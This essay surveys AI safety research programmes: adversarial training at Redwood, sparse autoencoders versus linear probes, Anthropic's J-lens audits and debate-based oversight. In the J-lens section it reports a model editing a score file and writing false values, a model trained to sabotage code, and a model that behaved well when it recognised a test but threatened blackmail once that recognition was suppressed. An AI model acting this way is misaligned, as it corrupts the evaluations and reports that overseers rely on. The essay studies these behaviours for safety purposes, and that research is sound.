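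The task was also a problem, because a model that doesn't understand a sentence can let an injury through by accident, even if it is well aligned. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but Ziegler thought this would have taught the team little about alignment. Quintin Pope, a reader, found that GPT-3 judged Thomas's example correctly when he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model would naturally catch an example built to fool the classifier, and that the real test was how easily someone could find failures by attacking the new model. Pope answered that GPT-3 also got the example wrong when he asked it directly, so the step-by-step reasoning did seem to help, though neither of them had tried attacking the step-by-step version.

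To get a clean negative result, the team would first have had to show that the classifier caught both the attacks it had trained on and new ones of the same kind. The team would then have needed to run many more rounds of training, including attacks as severe as the failures it feared, until further rounds stopped helping. The remaining failures would have had to involve injuries that the model could recognise. Someone would also have had to decide beforehand how reliable the classifier had to be to count as a success, which Shlegeris had left open. If the classifier had still failed, the most likely explanation would have been a flaw in adversarial training itself.

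The team also found only two misses per classifier, too few to tell whether adversarial training had halved the failure rate or doubled it. To have a good chance of detecting a halving by random sampling, the team would have needed about 45 misses from the original classifier, which would have meant labelling more than two million snippets. Redwood's announcement put the cost of labelling 30,000 at about $10,000, so this would have cost roughly $750,000. "Adversarial training didn't reduce the random failure rate" is a fair report of what the team saw, but the data can't rule out a real improvement.

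A hypothetical example shows how little a failure like this should change anyone's mind. Suppose a team thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a method is sound, and that an unsound method always fails. If a sound method fails only 20 per cent of the time in a well-run experiment, a failure there should cut the team's confidence from 40 per cent to about 12. If even a sound method fails 95 per cent of the time in a badly run experiment, a failure there should cut it only to about 39 per cent. A team that mistook a badly run experiment for a well-run one would give up on the method too early.

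But a researcher attached to a method can use the same arithmetic to dismiss every failure as a bad experiment. Ziegler's explanations are better than that because each points to a specific change that somebody could make and test, such as more frequent updates or worse attacks. If a team made those changes, failed again and produced a new list, its explanations would start to look like excuses. Ziegler did take the result as evidence that nobody should expect robustness in hard settings while making lots of mistakes, though not as much evidence about easier settings and better execution.

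He could perhaps have given more weight to other people's failures. In March 2023 critics of Redwood called the outcome wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences without success. On that view, 40 per cent would be far too high a starting point. The comparison is imperfect, since most academic work concerns tiny changes to an image and Redwood let its attackers write any text they liked, but this difference made Redwood's task harder, so the critics had good grounds for expecting failure. Another researcher replied that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on.

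### What the team did next

Ziegler wrote that the team was still excited about adversarial training and considered it one of the most promising routes to reliability in high-stakes settings. But he ended the injury project. A reader, Rubi J. Hudson, asked why, given that the team had so many ideas for fixing it. Ziegler replied that the team could learn faster in simpler settings, and that making all the changes would basically mean starting from scratch anyway. He was right not to continue just because the team had already spent a year on the project, since that work would have done little to shorten what remained.

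The team chose simple tasks whose answers a computer could check, so it no longer had to wait for contractors. It wanted to know whether it had to train on the worst failures or whether training on weaker attacks would protect a model against stronger ones, and how often it had to update the model. The injury project had been ambiguous on these points. The new tasks were further from the real problem, and Ziegler admitted that many of the answers would not carry over perfectly to more advanced AI.

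Redwood worked on adversarial training only briefly. The critics of March 2023 understood that it had largely dropped the project by then. Some of Redwood's staff had worked on the theory of a "relaxed" version, in which the attacker may describe a situation where the model would fail without producing the exact input. Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt later said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that this work "didn't go anywhere".

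Redwood had also been trying to explain what happens inside neural networks. In late 2022 it devised a way to score such explanations and found the scores of existing ones unimpressive, which helped turn its leaders against that line of work as well. They later put much of their effort into AI control, which is research on ways to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were attracted to it partly because researchers can test such measures and improve them directly.

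## Sparse autoencoders: teams that left and teams that stayed

In late 2022, Redwood's leaders lost interest in explaining the insides of neural networks, shortly before many other researchers took up the same problem with a new tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE breaks a network's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. Much of the work on SAEs followed *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then tested them against a tool that needs far less compute and made SAEs a lower priority. Other researchers kept working on SAEs, although some of the most prominent have since changed tools.

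### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the network updates these numbers, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The numbers at a given layer are called that layer's activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 of them per token at each layer. Anyone with a copy of the model can print them out, but a single number is usually hard to interpret because it rises for several unrelated reasons.

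Reverse-engineering a network means using its activations and weights to work out what procedure it has learned, then describing that procedure so that a person can follow it. This is a bit like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers first need to find the network's equivalent of the program's variables, which don't seem to be individual activations.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across all 2,304 numbers. This lets it represent many more concepts than it has numbers. Only a few concepts apply to any one token, so the model can add their patterns together without too much interference. An SAE is supposed to separate that sum back into the individual patterns.

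The SAE is itself a small neural network, which researchers train on activations they have recorded from the model. Its encoder takes the activations for one token and gives a score to every entry in a large dictionary, setting nearly all of the scores to zero. Its decoder has a direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results, and the total should come close to the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity as small as possible:

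‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the reconstruction, and z₁ to zₘ for the scores. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, the second penalizes using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs drop the second term and limit the number of entries instead. Researchers call the entries latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

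In a toy example, a model has two activations, (3, 4), and the SAE's dictionary has three directions: "French" is (1, 0), "legal" is (0, 1) and "cooking" is (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct (3, 4) exactly as 3 of "French" plus 4 of "legal", or as 5 of "cooking". Training favours the lower total score, so the SAE uses "cooking", which scores 5 rather than 7. If the text was a French contract, "cooking" is wrong even though the reconstruction is perfect. Training won't correct the mistake, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to train against.

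To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or ask another language model to do so. In early SAEs trained on small models, researchers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms. They later trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

If such a list were complete and accurate, a safety researcher could read through every concept a model has, including ones nobody had thought to look for, and see which were active when it gave a particular answer. She would not have to rely on what the model wrote about itself. Sam Marks, who has built tools with SAEs, thinks many people, maybe most, were excited about them because they seemed a step towards this kind of plan, which he calls "enumerative safety".

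### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

A linear probe is much simpler than an SAE. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits one weight to each number in the activations. To classify a new request, she multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Unlike an SAE, which finds thousands of concepts without labels, a probe finds only the one that somebody chose and labelled, but it takes very little compute to train.

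A probe can also take an SAE's latents as input. A sparse probe uses only one or a few latents, while a dense probe uses all the original activations.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of the two. They had put a lot of effort into SAEs and were unsure how well the method worked. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day serve ambitious purposes, the method should already let somebody do something new. They wanted a task with a measurable result that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might do better, so they chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

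They expected dense probes to do at least as well as sparse ones on familiar data, but thought sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar data. A dense probe can use any quirk that happens to separate the training examples, such as punctuation. A probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have to rely on relevant ones, like danger or violence, and these should still work when the data changes.

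The team used Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model above. It trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The unfamiliar set contained 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmful requests that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked harmful.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on both familiar sets and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar one. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was clearly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

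The researchers then suspected that training the SAEs on general text had hurt their performance on a task about conversations. They trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations, and separately fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. These attempts to improve the losing method make the team's result more convincing than a single comparison would have been.

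Another experiment, in which the team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, suggested part of the reason. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. The SAE was discarding information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar data.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. While inspecting the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, because all the harmful examples were instructions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues admitted that this was slightly unfair to the SAEs, since the dense probe might otherwise have learned to look for question marks and done worse on unfamiliar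 data. They also thought they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had done something similar with simpler methods.

### From one bad result to a change of priorities

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but said those results alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported negative results at about the same time. Kantamneni and colleagues tried sparse probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they rarely beat other methods. The exceptions were mostly cases where the labels were very unreliable, and possibly cases where data was scarce. Farrell and colleagues got poor results using SAEs to make a model forget something, and Wu and colleagues got poor results using them to steer a model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

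SAEs had a few successes. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, found that they had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. But most of the successes measured against a proper baseline were on narrow tasks, such as recognising whether a string is a regular expression (a search pattern that programmers use). Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat the alternatives should be easier to find.

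Several weak results can justify a change that one can't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the team had thought it 50 per cent likely that SAEs were a big step forward, and that a failure on any given task was twice as likely if they weren't. One failure would reduce the 50 per cent to 33, and four independent failures would reduce it to about 6. The actual failures were only partly independent. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also among Kantamneni's co-authors, and several of the studies may have suffered from the same faults in the available SAEs. The probability would therefore be somewhere between 6 and 33 per cent, which is still a good reason to move some people to other work.

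The team claimed less than its critics sometimes suggest. It thought the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but it did not say that they were useless or that nobody should study them, and it did not rule out returning to them. It said that it couldn't confidently tell permanent flaws from fixable ones. One known flaw is that a specific latent can activate in place of a more general one, leaving gaps in what the general latent detects. The Matryoshka SAE, which makes a small change to the training objective, seemed to have reduced this problem. The team wanted more work on such flaws and less on improving reconstruction scores.

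### The December 2025 pivot

Nine months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team described a much wider pivot. The team no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. It now picked problems that it thought mattered for making very capable AI go well, tried the simplest methods on them first and judged progress by proxy tasks. It also limited open-ended exploration, usually to about two weeks before a review.

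In the account, the team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. It designed SAEs that improved this score and showed that the method could be applied to large models without breaking. But nobody could say how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a slightly lower error made possible. The team had wanted to know whether SAEs could make any activation readable, and felt it had learned little about that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper.

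This resembles failures in which a method succeeds on a measure that turns out not to matter. The scores were rising, so the team had no obvious reason to check whether the measure mattered. It learned far more from the probing task, where it had made a prediction that could be wrong.

Nanda's team said that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model's behaviour, but this second prediction also failed. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction that they subtract from the activations to weaken a concept. When they weakened the concept "I am being tested", the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better than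 this very simple tool.

It is hard to judge whether the team was attached to SAEs in 2024, but its own account offers some evidence. The team described a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. It also thanked a colleague, Rohin Shah, for being right about many of its new principles well before the rest of the team, so some of the arguments for working differently were available before the experiments failed. But SAEs were new in early 2024, and most of the results against them came later. Continuing for a year with a promising method that had undergone few proper tests isn't obviously unreasonable, and people looking back on a disappointment may be too hard on themselves.

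The team looked for a task where its favourite method ought to win, reported that the method lost, and turned to other work within a year. It answered the suspicion that it was just trying to prove itself useful to Google by saying that it had a lot of freedom to choose its work. It also responded to the objection that it was simply giving up, agreeing that in a strictly technical sense it was, because it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely.

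### The objection that this was the wrong test

Marks thought that Smith and colleagues had really tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He was grateful for the answer but didn't think it was much evidence about SAEs. In his view, even a perfect SAE, which broke every activation into understandable concepts with nothing missing, might not give sparse probes any advantage on unfamiliar data. "Harmful intent", for example, could be a mixture of very many concepts, and a probe restricted to 20 of them would miss some.

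The objection is a good one, and the DeepMind team had already partly conceded it. In its original post, the team wrote that in hindsight it had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The result is still relevant, though. A member of the team replied to Marks that if people justify SAEs by their practical uses, SAEs should do well on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with performance slightly worse than the probe's, but the large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

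Marks also disagreed about what the DeepMind team should conclude. He regards a probe as ordinary machine learning if it is used only as a classifier and nobody tries to interpret it. If such a probe beats an SAE, he thinks researchers should become less optimistic about interpretability in general, at least for that task. To him, a team that drops SAEs for another interpretability method has drawn too narrow a lesson. One person who had worked on the early experiments replied that they had become less hopeful about interpretability as a whole and had mostly left it.

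Marks thought it fairer to test a use in which a human's understanding of the latents helps. He and his colleagues had started with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. It had learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession were correlated in the training data. They looked through the SAE's latents for those about gender and switched them off. This required no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which most other methods would need.

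Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks acknowledged that the task had therefore been easier than he thought, and that he had become less confident that the technique would work on harder ones. He still thought the general argument was sound, because sometimes nobody can collect data that isolates the thing they want to remove. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such situations would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

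### Discovery and auditing

The two sides agree more about discovery. Researchers working with the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study why models make things up, and found latents that were active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in question. By strengthening or weakening these latents, they could get the model to invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or the reverse. They had not been looking for these latents, and would not have found them with a probe, because they would have had to think of the concept first and label examples of it.

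SAEs have also helped researchers find a hidden goal that others trained into a model. But this success has the same weakness as the biographies, because searching the model's training data by meaning was a good baseline for the task. Marks pointed this out himself and concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than people had realised.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs are powerful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but researchers who do know are better off building a dataset and studying it directly. This seems to fit the results so far. It also means that someone who uses SAEs to generate ideas, and checks them by other means, has little reason to stop because of the probing experiment.

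### Staying with the goal and changing the tool

A few days after the DeepMind pivot, Leo Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks fully. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He had been the lead author of the paper that scaled SAEs to GPT-4.

He argued that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and a trick that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. He compared relying on such a trick to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Full understanding would also help tell apart two explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is well behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

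Gao argued that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work by replacing parts of a model with their explanation of those parts and seeing how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. He saw real progress on weaker versions. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

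The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as Gao partly acknowledged. His team gets these simple circuits by training new models designed to be readable, while the 2022 team explained an existing model. He also said the approach itself can't scale to the most advanced models, and that he hoped to learn from an "interpretable GPT-1" how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

One reader replied that full understanding is impossible, because an AI system absorbs much of the detail of the world and no person can know all of it. The reader thought a more modest aim, such as answering particular questions reasonably well, was achievable, but didn't see how it differed from what the pragmatists were doing. Another reader saw a real difference, arguing that if developers use a partial tool to catch bad behaviour and then train against what it finds, they also train the model to evade the tool,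 and that a deeper understanding may hold up better.

Gao no longer uses the SAE as his main example, so he has kept the goal but changed the method. Anthropic made a similar change in its most recent work. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chances of producing each token, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The averages let them translate the activations at any point into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce. Each direction corresponds to a word from the start, so researchers don't have to guess its meaning by reading examples, as they do with an SAE latent.

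Much like the SAE, the J-lens still treats activations as sums of a few active directions. Gurnee and colleagues think their word directions cover a small and unusually important part of a much larger collection. They call the lens imperfect. It gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network, and it misses concepts that need more than one token, although they discuss ways to extend it.

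Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the company used the lens to audit its models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the scores. As the model wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. In another case, Anthropic had trained a model to write sabotaged code. When that model was about to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which did not appear for an unmodified model.

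In the most striking case, a staged scenario gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail. The model never took it, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This result calls for a little caution, because Nanda's team had pointed out, about Anthropic's earlier steering experiment with the same model, that weakening a concept can also disturb related concepts and so cause bad behaviour. The team didn't think this had happened in that experiment, but thought it was important to check.

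These uses give Anthropic a reasonable case for continuing to study model internals, but they don't show that it should continue with SAEs, because the results came from another tool.

### How close random baselines come

Two other groups have asked whether the usual SAE scores would fall if there were nothing worthwhile to find. Their results make those scores look like much weaker evidence.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, an open family ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used its descriptions to identify where those latents were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models,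 the resulting interpretability scores were about as good for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a separate check, in which Heap and colleagues fed the trained model noise instead of words.

They suggested that language itself might be responsible. Most words appear rarely, and a random network may pass on enough of that pattern for an SAE to pick it up. They also found that latents in random networks tended to respond to one particular token or a handful of them, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. So the SAEs probably did find something that the trained models had learned, but nobody could tell this from the average score. Earlier studies of one-layer models and chess-playing models had found clear differences between trained and random networks, which suggests that the problem depends on the model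 and the data.

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data so that they knew which concepts the SAEs should find. They made up 3,200 concepts, compressed them into 100 numbers with about 20 concepts active at a time, and trained four leading types of SAE. When some concepts were common and others rare, as in real text, the SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones. The best type recovered 43 per cent. In an easier version where all concepts were equally common, that type recovered almost all of them, while another found just 3. As in the French contract example, an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while learning the wrong concepts.

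They then turned to real models and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In one version the directions in the dictionary stayed completely random. In another the encoder did. In a third the directions could change, but only within a fixed distance of their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, the best of these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Closest random baseline |
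|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of sparse probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling these baselines "random" is slightly misleading, because the one that came closest to fully trained SAEs was usually the third, in which every direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, this leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with a completely random part did worse on some measures, scoring about 0.6 for reconstruction and about 0.6 for editing facts, where fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74. But SAEs with random directions matched trained ones on sparse probing in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will line up with almost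 any concept by chance.

They say their results are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method, which seems right. The results support the DeepMind team's complaint that it had learned little from better reconstruction scores. The results also remove one reason for staying with SAEs, since a high interpretability score no longer shows that an SAE has found concepts the model uses. A specific discovery, like the latents for things a model knows about, can still be good evidence, but researchers should check that a random dictionary wouldn't produce the same effect.

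### What the two sides disagree about

Experiments could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could build artificial data with known concepts and check whether even a perfect SAE helps a probe on unfamiliar examples, which would help them decide how much weight to give DeepMind's result. They could compare SAEs with plain searches and other methods that need little compute at discovering things nobody had predicted. They could test whether better training removes the known flaws. The DeepMind team sees no sign that the reconstruction error is going away, but one type of SAE can do far better than others on Korznikov's artificial data.

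Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for. Marks expected that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version would already be useful. He treated SAEs as a clever way of grouping activations and never counted on a complete list of concepts, so the bad news bothered him less. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list would probably have to change their minds a lot. He also attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unforeseen problems, and suspected that the DeepMind researchers attributed nearly all of it to that. People with such different aims can accept every number in the table above and still reasonably disagree about whether to continue with SAEs.

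Researchers can also disagree about how long to wait. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* aims for work that pays off within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five, in case very capable AI arrives by then. It adds that frequent feedback would still help if such AI were 20 years away. One of Gao's supporters thought an agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. By that standard, a few disappointing years are only weak evidence against it.

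A critic of the DeepMind pivot objected to this way of choosing research. Newton and Darwin, the critic wrote, could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had only considered plans likely to work within ten years. Someone who disagreed replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both Nanda and Gao, argues that each camp is right about something important and is missing something else.

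In practice they are closer than this suggests. Nanda's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. The reader who told Gao that full understanding was impossible also liked most of the agendas Gao had listed and wanted people to keep working on them. They disagree mostly about what the next researcher should work on. Nanda's team thinks too many researchers choose curiosity-driven science because they enjoy it, but admitted that it found it pretty hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

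## AI safety via debate: repairing a method after a counterexample

In 2020, supporters of AI safety via debate reported that in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often win in a way they didn't know how to prevent. Some of them went on to other work, while others spent the next six years changing the rules of debate.

### How a debate is supposed to work

Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, human judgements provide the training signal, but in debate the judge also hears from an opponent that can win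 by exposing mistakes.

Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where it was true. In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to judge this last point, rather than compare every destination.

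Irving and colleagues also had a mathematical reason for hope. They showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle a huge class of problems, including many that would take far too long to solve directly. For example, suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below 1,048,576. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of these figures must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

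"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing debaters chose the pixels.

### The flaw that supporters found

Irving then hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate on people. Human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that Barnes quickly found and fixed several flaws, then got stuck on one. An early flaw was that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the fix was to save a copy of the debater with each statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant.

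The flaw that remained is called the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) explained how a dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false answer without either debater knowing which step is wrong. The dishonest debater argues for a series of claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right but would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim.

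An honest debater can know that a conclusion is false and still not find the mistake. For example, mathematicians have quick tests which show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A liar can claim that such a number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater may have no practical way to find out which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a debate, but as far as they could tell, they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying.

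Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that depends on every step, and one step is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. Bob picks a step at random, so 99 times out of 100 the judge finds no error and Alice wins. AI systems trained on debates like this would learn to lie.

The judge can't solve this by demanding that Bob point to the mistake, because a lying Bob could also claim that a sound argument contained a mistake he couldn't locate. A judge who starts out thinking Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, then checks one random step and finds it correct, should still think there is a 49.7 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 95 steps, which would leave little point in holding a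 debate.

The 2018 proof is still correct, because perfect debaters would have the computing power to find the bad step, but real debaters don't have that power. Barnes and Christiano noted that Irving and others had raised this worry years earlier, and added that people arguing in ordinary language could exploit this weakness often and in a way that was hard to tell from honest debate. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They also believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments of either kind.

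### Who left and who stayed

Barnes and Christiano expected to learn more from machine-learning experiments or theory than from further debates between people. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which looked for other ways to find out what a model knows. Barnes was still at OpenAI that April, when she explained debate on the podcast AXRP (2021). She later founded METR, which measures what AI models can do. It is unclear how much the flaw influenced either move.

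Irving kept working on debate as he changed employers several times. He led a team at OpenAI and then, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*, the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. According to his *Reflections on AISI*, he joined the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024 and left two years later to found a new nonprofit.

The first repair, from DeepMind, was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). It proposed rules that let an honest debater with realistic computing power beat a dishonest one with far more. But the debaters had to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short. The repair therefore gave up much of debate's appeal, which was that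 debaters could skip most of the argument.

Meanwhile, other researchers tested simpler debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Language-model judges were right 48 per cent of the time without debate and 76 per cent with it, while human judges went from 60 to 88 per cent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises these and earlier experiments as showing that judges are more accurate with debate than with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

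Much of this benefit seems to come from hiding the text from the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that most positive findings about debate come from such experiments, which create an artificial obstacle. The experiments are also weak evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a debater can often refute a lie about a story by quoting the right passage. They also set a lower standard than Barnes, who wanted judges to be right with very high reliability. The judges' 88 per cent accuracy is impressive mainly because it is much higher than 60 per cent.

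### How prover-estimator debate changes the rules

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong. They continue until they reach something the judge can check directly. Alice can also win points by showing that Bob's estimates in one round don't fit those in the next.

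Bob can now deal with the flawed 100-step argument. He says the conclusion is almost certainly false and each step has a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either. If she picks a step at random and says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 if it is one of the 99 sound steps and loses 0.99 if it is the flawed one, so on average she gains nothing. She also earns little for her original claim, because that reward depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with it.

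But Bob can give exactly the same estimates when Alice is honest and all 100 steps are right. Alice can truthfully object that they are too low. Because each is off by only 0.01, though, she gets almost nothing for the objection, and her correct argument fails even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that honest debaters have a *stable* argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so one percentage point of doubt about each step can destroy the conclusion. Suppose instead that Alice claims most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Bob can overturn the majority only by rejecting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter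 of those on Alice's side, so ρ is only 4. He has to lower his estimates for the studies on her side by 25 percentage points on average, and Alice can gain a lot by challenging one of those estimates.

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob in a debate of d rounds. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore has a reason to be right as often as possible. The second part holds whether or not her argument is stable. If she has only fragile arguments, the judge may reject something true, but she still can't profit from a falsehood that neither side can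 locate.

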